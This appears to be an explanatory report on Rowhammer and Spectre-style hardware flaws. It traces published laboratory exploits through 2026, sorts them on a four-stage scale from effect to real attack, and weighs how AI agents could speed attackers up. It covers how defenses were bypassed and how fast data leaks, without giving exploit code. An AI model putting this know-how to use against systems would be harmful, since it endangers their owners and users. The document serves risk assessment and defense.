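# From known hardware flaws to working attacks: the record of Rowhammer and transient execution, and what it means for AI misuse

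## Hardware flaws, and the stages between a flaw and a real attack

A hardware flaw is a weakness in the physical or logical design of a chip. Rowhammer, public since 2014, is a flaw in main memory. A program that repeatedly accesses one row of a memory chip can change data in neighboring rows that it is not allowed to access. Transient-execution flaws, public since January 2018 under the names Spectre and Meltdown, are in the processor. The processor starts some work early and then discards it, but that work leaves traces from which a program can infer secrets. Researchers have built many working attacks on both kinds of flaw in laboratories, but there is almost no public record of criminals or spies using them. This gap between knowledge and use matters to people who study AI misuse because AI systems that write programs and run experiments might narrow it.

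### How memory holds a bit

The main memory of nearly every computer is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Each cell has a capacitor, which holds an electric charge, and a transistor, which controls access to it. The capacitor's charge determines whether the cell holds a 1 or a 0. This charge leaks away, so the memory system has to restore, or "refresh", every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds.

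Memory cells sit in rows, and the cells in each row share a wire called the wordline. To read or write a row, the chip opens it by changing the voltage on that wire, then closes it. Over the years, manufacturers have made memory cheaper by shrinking the cells and packing them closer together, so each cell holds less charge and its neighbors disturb it more.

Mutlu and Kim (2019), in *RowHammer*, explain that when the voltage on one wordline switches back and forth many times, some cells in nearby rows leak charge so much faster than usual that they lose their data before the next refresh. The result is a bit flip, in which a stored 1 turns into a 0, or the reverse, without any program having written to it. Mutlu and Kim give three possible physical causes: electrical noise that briefly and partly opens the neighboring row, conductive bridges between parts that should be separate, and stray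 high-energy charge carriers. They could not examine the chips at that level, but at least two major manufacturers confirmed all three as potential causes.

Rowhammer is a security problem because operating systems rely on memory isolation to keep programs apart. Reading an address should change no data, and writing should change only the data at that address, but Rowhammer breaks both rules. The flips are also repeatable. A cell that has flipped once will very likely flip again under the same conditions, so an attacker can plan to use a fault that looks random. In the original tests, 110 of the 129 memory modules showed the problem. *Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023) reports that it has become much worse as chips have grown denser, and that without mitigation, bits in newer chips flip after orders of magnitude fewer accesses.

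### Why processors work ahead

A processor can wait several hundred clock cycles for a value to arrive from main memory, according to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced Spectre. Programs constantly reach forks where the next step depends on such a value. Instead of waiting, the processor predicts the direction from past behavior, saves a checkpoint and continues down the predicted path. A correct prediction saves time, and after a wrong one the processor returns to the checkpoint, having lost little compared with waiting. Because the program's results are correct either way, engineers long assumed that wrong predictions did not affect security.

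The cache made that assumption false. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor, so a second request for the same data takes much less time. CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018), a notice from a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the processor undoes the direct effects of discarded work but not the changes in the cache.

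As a simplified example, suppose the discarded work accessed memory location A if a secret bit was 0, and location B if it was 1. If a later read of A is fast and a read of B is slow, the secret bit was 0. Repeating this for other bits can reveal a password or an encryption key. The timing here is a side channel, which is an unintended source of information.

A chip can leak in this way while doing what its specification requires. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google engineers, shows this with a mathematical model of a processor. The model separates the state a program is supposed to see, such as the contents of memory, from hidden state that exists only for speed, such as the contents of the cache. A processor is correct if its hidden states always correspond to the right visible ones. Many hidden states can correspond to the same visible state,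 so two computations can end in identical visible states but different hidden ones. Some hidden states make later operations faster, so a program can tell them apart by timing those operations. Mcilroy and colleagues therefore class the speculation flaws as design flaws rather than bugs, and they put the number of affected processors in the billions.

They also explain why Spectre was worse than earlier timing attacks. Earlier attacks could reveal only computations that a program actually performed, so engineers could protect the relatively few programs that handled valuable secrets. Spectre exposes the results of computations that should never have happened, including data that no program was using at the time.

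Meltdown, disclosed alongside Spectre, exploits a different shortcut. Processors execute some instructions out of order. On vulnerable chips, the instructions after a forbidden read could run before the processor enforced the restriction. The term "transient execution" covers both attacks.

### Corrupting data and leaking it

Rowhammer corrupts data by flipping bits in memory. A flipped bit in the table that records which memory a program may use can let that program take control of the whole machine. Transient execution attacks leak data without changing anything on the victim's computer, but the leak can expose the keys and passwords that protect it. Mutlu also lists Rowhammer attacks whose purpose was to obtain confidential data.

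Rowhammer and transient execution attacks normally require the attacker to be running code on the victim's machine already. For Spectre and Meltdown, CERT/CC wrote that this takes a valid account or a separate break-in, though a script in a web page is sometimes enough. It rated the risk highest for machines shared by many customers, as in cloud computing, and much lower for single-user systems where outsiders have no ready way to run code. *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, likewise describes attackers starting with phishing, a malicious advertisement or a malicious script. Mutlu and Kim cite an exception, a Rowhammer attack on a remote computer through a network protocol that gives direct access to memory. But these flaws are usually useful in the middle of an intrusion, when the intruder often has other ways to get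 what they want.

### Why chips in the field are hard to repair

A mitigation is any change in hardware, firmware or software that blocks an attack or makes it harder. Vendors fix most software flaws by releasing corrected code, but a chip's circuits can't be changed after it leaves the factory.

The response to Spectre and Meltdown showed how hard hardware flaws are to fix. VentureBeat (2018) reported that CERT at first told users that "fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware", but dropped the advice within a day. VentureBeat suggested that this might be because nobody was making unaffected processors. CERT/CC later acknowledged that replacing processors already in use is not practical and recommended updates, many of which slow the computer down. CISA also warned that Microsoft's early 2018 patches for certain versions of Windows contained a new vulnerability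 that let ordinary programs read and write the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system.

The immediate remedy for memory chips was to refresh them more often, which slows them down and uses more energy. Almost all system vendors did this after 2014, and Mutlu calls it the only practical option for chips already in use. Manufacturers then built defenses into new chips, and researchers found ways around several of them. In 2025, after getting around defenses in the DDR5 generation of memory, the team at ETH Zürich and Google noted that installed chips "cannot be updated" and would stay vulnerable for many years, as quoted in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025). Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes a stronger defense, an approved standard under which memory counts the accesses to every row and raises an alert when there are too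 many. The DDR5 systems in use when Google wrote did not support it.

A hardware flaw can remain unfixed for as long as people use the machine. An attacker who needs five years to learn to exploit it may still find victims, which is seldom true of a software flaw that has a patch.

### Four stages

An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw to do something the system's rules forbid. A proof of concept is code that shows an effect is real, usually on a machine its author controls. People call flaws "exploitable" whether they are close to a real attack or far from one, and four stages help to distinguish these cases.

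1. **Effect shown.** Researchers produce the physical or timing effect on real hardware, and can do it again. For a memory flaw, the evidence is changed bits in rows that no program wrote to. For a leak, it is the recovery of a value the researchers planted, more often than chance would allow.
2. **Laboratory exploit with a real security consequence.** A program without special rights takes control of the machine, or obtains a secret that matters, such as another program's encryption key. The researchers own the machine and have usually chosen its parts and software to suit.
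3. **Success on machines the tester did not prepare.** Somebody else chose the chips, the settings and the workload. The evidence is a success rate over a stated set of such machines, with the failures included.
4. **Use by real attackers.** Someone uses the flaw in the wild, that is, against victims who did not consent. The evidence is a forensic trace, a captured tool or a credible report of an incident.

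Rowhammer went from the first stage to the second in about a year. The effect was public in 2014, and in 2015 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, had an exploit that took over a whole system. Spectre reached both stages at almost the same time, and the line between them is less clear. In one demonstration, Kocher and colleagues read a secret from a victim program they had written for the purpose. In another, their JavaScript code read data from the browser running it, which is closer to what an attacker would want.

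Existing scales have fewer intermediate stages. Version 4.0 of CVSS, a widely used standard for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities, grades exploit maturity as unreported, proof of concept or attacked, with a further value for "not defined" (Rapid7, 2023). A bit flip on a test bench and an exploit that works on half of all office computers could both be graded as proof of concept.

The fourth stage has an official test. CISA keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, and its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not count, but failed attempts do, including attacks on honeypots, decoy machines that defenders set up to attract intruders. Counting failed attempts is sensible for a warning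 list, but it makes the test less suited to measuring how far a flaw has progressed toward a real attack, because a failed attempt shows that attackers are interested in the flaw, not that it works for them.

The catalog could also omit a hardware flaw that attackers are using. CISA adds a vulnerability only when the affected organization can take a clear action, such as installing an update, so a flaw in memory chips that nobody can update might not qualify. Attacks might also go undetected, since CISA cautioned in its 2018 alert that ordinary antivirus programs might miss Spectre and Meltdown. A flaw's absence from the catalog is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that attackers have not used it.

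The word "exploitable" can mean quite different things, as an invented flaw shows. Suppose a processor's multiplication unit keeps a faint trace of the last number it handled. A university group plants numbers in one program and recovers a few digits from another. In their paper, "exploitable" means that the information is there. A year later, a second group extracts a complete encryption key on its own computer in eleven hours, with every other program shut down and a version of the victim software they know well. For this group, "exploitable" means that experts can do real damage under conditions they control.

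The group then tries the same code, with permission, on sixty computers in other departments, and it works on four. The rest have a later revision of the chip, different software or too many other programs running. "Exploitable" now means that the attack works on about one machine in fifteen. For a thief who has already broken into a company's server, the flaw is exploitable only if those odds, and those eleven hours, are better than searching the disk for a file of passwords.

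### What a delay means for AI misuse

A threat model is an explicit account of who might attack, how, at what cost and with what harm. An AI misuse threat model adds what an AI system would contribute. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much AI improves an attacker's success, speed or cost compared with the same attacker working without it. If a skilled team could adapt the invented exploit to a new computer in a month, but would need only a week with an AI agent (a model that runs tools, sees the results and continues towards a goal), the uplift is three weeks. For a novice who would never have managed it without AI, the uplift is the whole attack. We therefore can't tell much about uplift from an impressive demonstration by an AI system until someone compares it with what people achieve using published papers and ordinary tools.

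Uplift also depends on which step of an attack the AI helps with. Help changes little unless it is with the bottleneck, the step that most limits whether the attack gets done. A long delay between a flaw becoming public and attackers using it is a sign that a bottleneck exists, but it doesn't show which step that is.

Most vulnerabilities never reach the fourth stage. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, which rests on data going back to 2019, reports that attackers had used less than 4 percent of them. Of those, attackers used 42 percent on the day of disclosure and 75 percent within 28 days. By that standard, it is unsurprising when a hardware flaw goes unused, and if one has gone unused for years, attackers seem more likely to have passed it over than to be still working on it. But the comparison is loose, because hardware flaws stay open, while software flaws dominate such figures and patches close many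 of them within months, which gives attackers reason to hurry.

If the delay comes from scarce skill, AI may shorten it. Some evidence supports this explanation. Google notes that an attacker who wants to get past current Rowhammer defenses needs an in-depth understanding of the particular memory system, and that the built-in protections are proprietary and differ between manufacturers and models. CERT/CC rated Spectre difficult because the attack has to fit each victim's software. An AI agent might plausibly help with this kind of patient technical work, which has to be repeated for every new target. But the work can also require equipment that an AI model does not supply, such as the purpose-built circuit boards Google's researchers needed to study the memory chips.

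If the delay comes from weak incentives, AI may not shorten it. An attacker who can get the same data with a stolen password has little use for a Rowhammer exploit, even one that is easier to build. AI could change that choice by making hardware attacks much easier, but it may also make phishing and software exploits easier, so that attackers still prefer them. CERT/CC's rating of Meltdown suggests one way to test whether weak incentives or scarce skill explains the delay. It judged Meltdown easy to exploit because the same code works on most vulnerable machines. If attackers also ignored Meltdown on computers whose owners had not installed the patches, scarce skill would be a poor explanation for that.

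## Laboratory demonstrations of Rowhammer, 2014 to 2026

Researchers have had to turn Rowhammer from a known flaw into a working attack several times, because each new generation of memory came with new defenses. The dates roughly show how long skilled people need to turn bit flips into control of a machine, and how long a defense delays them.

### From the test bench to laptops and phones

Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, ran the original tests on memory modules, the small circuit boards that hold a computer's memory chips. Bits flipped in 110 of the 129 modules tested. The affected modules came from all three major manufacturers and included every tested module made in 2012 or 2013. Mutlu and Kim add that the oldest dated from 2010. The tests used a purpose-built rig, with circuit boards that issued each memory command directly and a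 heated chamber kept at about 50°C. The results therefore show what can happen in the chips, but are much weaker evidence of what a program on an ordinary computer can do to them.

On ordinary computers, Kim and colleagues tested only one memory module, in three Intel systems and one AMD system. Over two runs, each Intel system produced between 16,000 and 23,000 bit flips, and the AMD system produced 59. Since the module was the same, the difference of several hundredfold came from the rest of the machine. They ran these tests in a stripped-down diagnostic environment without a normal operating system. They thought they could turn the effect into an attack "with some engineering effort", but left that to others.

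Seaborn and Dullien (2015) built working attacks within about nine months. They tested 29 available laptops, all with DDR3 memory, and saw bit flips in 15. They warned that the sample was too small to be representative, and 16 of the 29 were the same model. Of those 16, all eight with one manufacturer's memory chips had flips, but only two of the eight with another's did, so a buyer could not have told from the model name which laptops were more prone to flips.

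The researchers then wrote two exploits. One escaped from Native Client, a Google system for running untrusted programs in a restricted environment. The other, the whole-system takeover published by Project Zero, started as an ordinary Linux program and gained kernel privileges. This second exploit worked on a computer with little else running, and the researchers expected that it might need more work to succeed on a busy one. The figure of 15 in 29 counts laptops that had bit flips. The researchers gave no success rate for the exploit across those 15.

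In 2016 VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam, flipped bits in 18 of 27 Android phones, although some researchers had suspected that phone hardware accessed memory too slowly for Rowhammer. The group also built Drammer, an exploit that could hide in an app with no special permissions and take full control of the phone. According to the group, it was the first exploit to do this on Android without relying on a software vulnerability. This sample was also lopsided. Fifteen of the phones were LG Nexus 5s, and bits flipped in 12 of those but in only one of the six newer 64-bit models.

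VUSec also showed where such an exploit would fit in a real intrusion. In a demonstration video, a victim opens a malicious link, a known software flaw gives the attacker limited access to the phone, and Drammer turns that into full control. The group used this combination on Dutch television, on an audience member's phone. Because the phone was not the researchers' own, the demonstration comes close to the third stage, but a single success does not establish a success rate.

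### DDR4 and the defense inside the chip

By then manufacturers had a more targeted defense than faster refreshing. Target Row Refresh (TRR) is a family of schemes that try to detect heavily accessed rows and give their neighbors an extra refresh. Intel built a version into some server processors as early as 2014. Memory makers announced that DDR4, the next generation of memory, would have TRR, and later advertised DDR4 modules as free of Rowhammer.

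The earliest DDR4 was still vulnerable to Rowhammer. *Row hammer*, a presentation from the South Korean university KAIST, cites a press report of DDR4 bit flips in March 2016. *TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) later gave one reason, reporting that industry contacts had confirmed that some early chips shipped with TRR switched off.

Frigo and colleagues tested 42 more recent modules. None of the known attacks produced any bit flips, which matched the manufacturers' claims. The team then studied the chips' defenses on a special rig and used what they learned to write a program that searches for new attacks. It found working attacks for 13 of the 42 modules, including some from all three major manufacturers, and for 5 of 13 phones. The search required no knowledge of a particular chip's defenses, so computer time replaced some of the expert analysis, although writing the program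 had first required a good deal of it.

When the team disabled the defenses, bits in some DDR4 chips flipped after about a third as many accesses as in the weakest DDR3 chips in 2014. The safety of DDR4 therefore depended on an undocumented mechanism inside the chip. Intel's defense in the processor might have been a second layer of protection, but the team found it inactive in every consumer system they tested. They suggest that this defense seemed unnecessary once memory makers were selling Rowhammer-free modules.

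*TRRespass* left open whether the 29 of 42 modules in which it flipped no bits were safe. Two further studies suggest that it found flips in only 13 mainly because of limits in its search program. *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) reports that standard attacks also flipped no bits in another 45 DDR4 modules. Attacks designed around each type of defense then flipped bits in a very large share of rows, in modules from all three vendors, and sometimes flipped as many as seven bits in one eight-byte piece of data. Ordinary error-correcting memory (ECC) repairs one wrong bit in such a piece and detects two, so it cannot be relied on against seven.

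In *BLACKSMITH* (2022), Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues then flipped bits in all 40 DDR4 modules they tested. The accompanying poster (also titled *BLACKSMITH*, 2022) reports that this was 2.6 times as many modules as the best earlier method could affect, which implies about 15 of the same 40. Because the modules were the same, the increase came from the new attack. The poster concludes that after nearly a decade of research and defenses, "we are perhaps in a worse situation" than when Rowhammer was discovered.

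Computers with AMD's Zen processors remained a gap in the record, although AMD made about a third of PC and server processors by 2024. In *ZENHAMMER*, Jattke, Wipfli and colleagues (2024) flipped bits in seven of ten DDR4 modules on one generation of these processors and six of ten on the next. TechRadar's *A new ZenHammer attack is targeting more AMD CPUs* reported these figures as attack success rates of 70 and 60 percent, but they are shares of modules and don't measure how often an attempt on a given computer would work.

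### DDR5

ZenHammer also produced the first published bit flips in DDR5, the current generation, but in only one module. AMD, which learned of the research in February 2024, said it was still assessing that result. For a while DDR5 looked considerably safer than DDR4. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to DDR5's TRR schemes, which have far fewer blind spots than the older ones.

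Phoenix, the attack they developed with Google, became public in September 2025, when it was entered in a vulnerability database (GCVE, *CVE-2025-6202*, 2025). It flipped bits in all 15 modules tested. According to SecurityWeek, it gained root access (full administrative control) on a PC with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. A typical attack may take longer.

All 15 modules came from SK Hynix. The researchers tested only one manufacturer because working out its defenses took so much effort, and they cautioned against assuming that other brands were safe. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* adds that they used one AMD platform and modules made between 2021 and 2024. Phoenix therefore shows that a standard DDR5 desktop can be compromised with Rowhammer, as Google said when announcing it, but only for one brand of memory on one type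 of processor. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack.

*System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations* (Jattke, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the Phoenix work, describes how the team first got past the defenses on a test rig and then had to adapt the attack to work from an ordinary PC. The thesis also reports that the two DDR5 devices whose underlying weakness the group measured were about as vulnerable as DDR4. DDR5 has an optional feature that lets the processor and the memory work together against Rowhammer, but none of the three Intel and AMD processors tested used it.

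### Graphics cards

Graphics cards have their own memory, of a type called GDDR, and for a decade nobody published a Rowhammer attack on it. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused eight bit flips on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that customers can also rent in the cloud. They got none on two other Nvidia cards, the RTX 3080 and the A100. They assumed that the attacker shares the card with the victim and can run ordinary programs on it, and that error correction is turned off, as some cloud providers allow.

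Eight flips were enough for the team to damage five image-recognition models. Changing one bit in a model cut its accuracy by between 56 and 80 percent, depending on the model. This already meets the second stage's test of a real security consequence, although the attacker spoils the victim's results without gaining control of anything.

In April 2026, three separate attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, used bit flips on the graphics card to gain privileges over the whole system (Lin, Qu and colleagues, *GPUThor*, 2026). GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only when the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of the computer's main memory a device can reach, was disabled. GPUBreach worked even when it was enabled. Turning on the card's error correction stopped all three, and Nvidia recommended this as the main defense.

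GPUThor was a response to that advice. Earlier attacks had produced only 16 to 758 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, so two flips rarely landed close enough together to defeat error correction. Lin and colleagues raised the figure to about 114,000 on the same model and to 377,000 on the A5000, not far below the worst results for DDR4. They also compared the old and new methods on all four cards with error correction off, keeping the later steps of the GPUBreach exploit unchanged. On the A6000, the new method cut the time for the complete attack from 21.9 hours, including 20.4 hours to find a usable flip, to about a minute.

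The evidence is more limited with error correction on, because the team could test only their own A6000. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them turn the feature on. In four sections of the A6000's memory, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it failed to detect. The undetected error let them take over the host computer even with the IOMMU enabled. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were usable, but the card's software shuts everything down about 10 milliseconds after such an error. Attacking the host with one of these errors also required the IOMMU to be off, as it commonly is on Ubuntu Linux. Preparation took about four days and the attack under two minutes, with the attacker as the card's only user.

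This is enough to show that error correction does not reliably stop Rowhammer. But the most serious result, control of the host with the other main protection in place, is based on one error in one card. Crashing the card is much easier. The A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program running on the card.

### Have the intervals shortened?

The table gives the time from the first public report of flips in each kind of memory to the first exploit that gained privileges.

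| Memory | First flips public | First privilege-gaining exploit | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | Mid-2014, Kim and colleagues | March 2015, Seaborn and Dullien | About 9 months |
| Phone memory | October 2016, VUSec | The same work | None |
| DDR4 | March 2016, press report cited by KAIST | Early 2020 at the latest, Frigo and colleagues | At most 4 years |
| DDR5 | March 2024, Jattke and colleagues | September 2025, Marazzi and colleagues | About 18 months |
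| Graphics memory (GDDR6) | July 2025, Lin and colleagues | April 2026, GPUBreach and parallel work | About 9 months |

The intervals follow no steady trend. The most recent is about as long as the first, and the DDR4 figure is only an upper limit, since someone may have exploited early, unprotected DDR4 well before 2020. The starting points are also debatable. Kim and colleagues note that Intel had filed patent applications on the problem by 2012, so the first interval was nearer three years for people inside the industry. Agreed delays before publication make the dates less exact still. Nvidia, for example, learned of the GPUHammer results in January 2025, about six months before the public did.

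The time from a defense to its published bypass varies even more. Faster refreshing proved insufficient almost immediately. The 2014 measurements already implied that doubling the refresh rate would not protect every module, and Seaborn and Dullien saw bit flips on a laptop after a firmware update that had probably raised the rate. The update slowed the flips, which had appeared within five minutes and now took almost 40 minutes. Google's November 2016 Android patch made the Drammer attack harder, but VUSec said immediately that the patch had not removed the problem.

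TRR lasted longest, about six years from the appearance of memory modules that supported it, in about 2014, to *TRRespass*. The improved version lasted about four years, counting from 2021, the date of the oldest DDR5 modules in the Phoenix tests. The comparable period for graphics cards is at most 15 months, from January 2025, when Nvidia first heard of Rowhammer on its cards, to April 29, 2026, when Lin and colleagues told the company about GPUThor.

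The last figure, 15 months, isn't really comparable with the earlier six years and four years, so the three don't establish a shrinking trend. Nvidia did not design its error correction to stop deliberate attacks, and researchers had already defeated error correction in ordinary computer memory. GPUThor's central idea also came from attacks on DDR4. This suggests only that experts can defeat an old defense quickly on new hardware once the methods exist, while a new design, such as the one in DDR5, still takes them years.

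Very few experts do this work. Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zürich is an author of *TRRespass*, *BLACKSMITH*, *ZENHAMMER* and *Phoenix*, and the same Toronto group produced both GPUHammer and GPUThor. The intervals therefore partly reflect how long a few experienced teams took and which problem each chose next. A criminal group starting from the published papers could be much slower, or it could be faster if the researchers have released their tools and the target resembles the machines in the paper.

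### What the percentages leave out

Even samples as small as those in these studies can be informative if they are random. *BLACKSMITH* found flips in all 40 of the DDR4 modules it tested. Had those modules been chosen at random, this result would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 93 percent of such modules were vulnerable. The equivalent figure for the 15 modules in *Phoenix* is 82 percent. But neither sample was random, and the *Phoenix* figure applies at most to SK Hynix modules.

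The results also depend as much on the attack as on the memory. Lin and colleagues ran both methods on the same A6000 and got 22 flips with GPUHammer and 57,247 with GPUThor. Anyone who had tested the card only with GPUHammer would have badly underestimated the risk. A module that passes today's tests may fail later ones, and Seaborn and Dullien gave the same warning about the laptops in which they saw no flips.

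However, an attacker needs the flip to land somewhere useful, on a machine that is busy with other work and whose memory the attacker did not choose. Most of the prevalence figures count modules with any flip, while most of the exploit results come from one or a few machines that the researchers had set up and could restart at will. Multiplying a prevalence figure by an exploit's laboratory success rate would not give the chance of taking over an unfamiliar computer, because the features that make a machine convenient to test may also make it easy to attack. Estimating that chance requires tests on other people's computers, which the later FLIPPYRAM study attempted.

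## Laboratory demonstrations of transient-execution attacks, 2018 to 2026

Vendors can do more to fix flaws in a processor already in use than in a memory chip, because they can update the operating system and often the processor's microcode, the low-level instructions inside it. Since 2018 researchers have repeatedly found ways around these fixes, and vendors have responded with further fixes. An exploit for a processor flaw may therefore stop working on most machines within months.

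### Why Meltdown closed and Spectre did not

Of the two flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, Meltdown was easier to exploit and easier to fix. It exposed the kernel's data because operating systems kept the kernel's memory mapped, meaning the processor could look up its addresses, while ordinary programs ran. Developers fixed this by unmapping that memory while a program ran and mapping it again when the kernel took over. *EntryBleed* explains that a few pages of memory still had to stay mapped so that the processor could switch between program and kernel. An attacker can use those pages to work out where the kernel sits in memory, which helps with other attacks.

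Spectre had no equivalent remedy, because it exploits prediction, and a processor that never predicted would be far slower. The original paper described two main variants. The first exploits wrong guesses about which way a conditional branch will go, and programmers can protect each dangerous branch they find. The second, Spectre v2, exploits jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs. The processor predicts the destination from earlier jumps, so an attacker who can influence the record of those jumps can make the kernel briefly run a piece of its own code that leaves a trace of a secret in the cache.

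Processors use several mechanisms to predict such jumps. One stores past destinations, another records the recent path through the program, and another predicts where a subroutine will return. Spectre v2 grew into a family of attacks because each mechanism works differently in different chip generations and vendors have had to defend them one by one.

Some later flaws were less persistent. Google (2023) compared two that leaked the contents of registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on. Downfall affected Intel Core processors from the 6th to the 11th generation, and Zenbleed affected AMD's Zen 2. Microcode updates fixed both. The Zenbleed fix took 65 days from the first report and had no measurable effect on speed, while the Downfall fix took almost a year and slowed some workloads by up to half. Zenbleed was found by fuzzing (running large numbers of automatically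 generated tests), whereas finding Downfall required analysis of the chip's internal design.

### Retbleed in 2022 and again in 2025

Google engineers invented retpoline, which was for several years the most widely used software defense against Spectre v2. It replaces risky jumps with return instructions, which end a subroutine and go back to the code that called it. This was safe only if attackers could not control how the processor predicted returns.

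Wikner and Razavi (2022), at ETH Zurich, showed in *RETBLEED* that under certain conditions the processor predicts returns in the same way as the jumps that retpoline was meant to remove. Their analysis tool found many exploitable returns in the Linux kernel. With Retbleed, an ordinary program could read the kernel's memory on fully patched machines, at 219 bytes per second on Intel's Coffee Lake processors and 3.9 kilobytes per second on AMD's Zen 2. Root (2025), in *Practical exploitation of Retbleed on AMD CPUs*, notes that the original demonstration took 90 minutes to obtain a user's password under ideal conditions.

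Intel responded by turning on an existing hardware restriction on affected systems, and AMD introduced jmp2ret, a new way of handling returns in the kernel. SecurityWeek reported that these fixes reduce performance by up to 28 percent.

Three years later Matteo Rizzo and Andy Nguyen of Google published a better exploit for the same flaw on Zen 2. According to Root, it read arbitrary memory at 13 kilobytes per second with 100 percent accuracy. That is only about 3.3 times the speed ETH Zurich had reported for Zen 2.

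The larger advance was in where the attack could start. *Retbleed Reloaded* (Raatni, 2025) reports that the exploit worked from a process as restricted as those in Google Chrome's sandbox, which is designed to confine malicious code. It also worked from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind cloud customers rent, and read the host machine's memory. It could list every process and virtual machine on the host, then target a particular secret, such as an encryption key. This would be useful to an attacker who had taken over a browser process or rented a virtual machine.

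The later work mainly turned a fast leak into a usable tool, but the attacker still had to know the configuration of the victim's kernel in advance. Root considers this a minor obstacle because many systems use standard configurations. Raatni still lists jmp2ret as a defense, which reduces performance by 5 to 6 percent, along with a stricter one that can slow some workloads by 55 to 60 percent. The most promising targets were therefore machines whose owners had declined to accept these slowdowns. In response, Google stopped running customers' code on Zen 2 servers in its cloud.

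As with the Rowhammer intervals, the three-year gap is only an upper limit on how long the work took, and two specialists may have needed only months. The working time matters more than the calendar dates for estimating what AI could add, but published papers rarely record it.

### Attacks on newer defenses

By 2025 the main defense in newer processors was isolation. The hardware stops the kernel from using predictions that ordinary programs have influenced. Intel's version, eIBRS, dates from late 2018.

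VUSec's *Training Solo* (2025) describes how to bypass isolation by making the kernel mistrain its own predictor, so no training has to cross the boundary. One exploit read kernel memory at 1.7 kilobytes per second, and VUSec tested it on two Intel designs, including the latest. VUSec lists all Intel processors with eIBRS and some Arm processors as affected by this type of attack. A second exploit reached 17 kilobytes per second by using a hardware defect in several older generations, including 9th- to 11th-generation Intel Core. The same defect let a virtual machine read the memory of the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, at 8.5 kilobytes per second. Intel released microcode updates and a new processor instruction, and the Linux developers released patches.

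In the same year, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi of ETH Zurich showed in *Branch Privilege Injection* that Intel's isolation could also fail outright. The predictor receives some of its information late, so it can record a prediction under the wrong privilege level. Grunwald (2025), in *Black Hat*, reported that the researchers demonstrated the attack at the Black Hat security conference by reading the system's password file from an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine with every protection enabled. The defect had been present since Intel introduced eIBRS.

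VMScape, also from ETH Zurich, assumes a more realistic attacker, who has only a rented virtual machine with default settings. According to the paper's summary, reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering (2025), the attack read the memory of an unmodified program that runs virtual machines on an AMD Zen 4 host. It read 32 bytes per second, and the data included disk encryption keys. The affected chips are AMD's Zen 1 through Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake. Root (2025), in *Virtual-machine escape*, reports that the attack is nearly 100 percent reliable and contrasts it with earlier research in which the attacker already had malware on the host. Linux received a patch that causes little slowdown in common use.

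Interrupt Injection, made public in August 2026, challenged an assumption behind several defenses. These defenses clean or isolate the predictor before the kernel uses it, and engineers assumed that an attacker could not interfere between the two steps. *TONTOU*, by Trujillo and Yan, showed that an ordinary program could do so with a well-timed interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its current work to handle something else.

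The complete exploit ran on one AMD Zen 2 machine with current Linux defenses. It needed no privileges beyond the ability to run code, and it read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97 percent accuracy. In five of ten attempts, it found the file that holds the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Each attempt took 18 minutes on average.

The evidence is much weaker on other chips. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers made the processor follow a false prediction in 0.75 percent of attempts on Zen 2, 0.22 percent on a recent Intel chip, 0.037 percent on an older Intel server chip, and none on AMD's Zen 4. The Intel tests used code that the researchers had added to the kernel themselves. Of the four stages, the attack has reached the second on Zen 2 but only the first on Intel.

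The vendors reacted differently. In *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026), AMD lists Zen 1 through Zen 4 as affected, although it notes that nobody has demonstrated the problem on Zen 3 or Zen 4. AMD engineers wrote a fix for Linux. Intel offers no new guidance in *TONTOU* (2026), because it says existing advice covers the behavior and it has seen no complete attack on its processors. Trujillo and Yan believe that such an attack is possible, because earlier research has found suitable leaking code in kernels. Intel's position is consistent with the results published so far, but the lack of a demonstrated attack offers little protection, since retpoline also looked adequate until the Retbleed attack.

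The most recent attack, Branch Target Reuse, appeared in September 2026. It targets software that compiles programs while they run, as web browsers do. Such software often deletes old code and puts new code in the same memory, but the processor may keep predictions based on the old code. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) reports a complete exploit that read kernel memory on modern Intel processors at 8 bytes per second with all protections enabled. According to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026), the exploit obtained the administrator's password hash in three to five minutes on a default installation of Ubuntu 24.04.

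The group had less success outside the kernel. In Firefox's JavaScript engine, it produced a proof of concept with an estimated rate of tens of bytes per second, but said that a full browser exploit would need more work. In GraalVM, an Oracle system for running programs in several languages, normal activity erased the predictions before the researchers could use them. Hardware vendors acknowledged the findings but thought protection should come from software. Oracle and the Linux developers have deployed fixes. The Linux fix clears old predictions before the kernel reuses the memory.

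### What a leak rate is worth

The fastest rate in these papers is about 3,000 times the slowest. The table converts each rate to the time needed to read one megabyte (a million bytes), assuming the rate stays constant.

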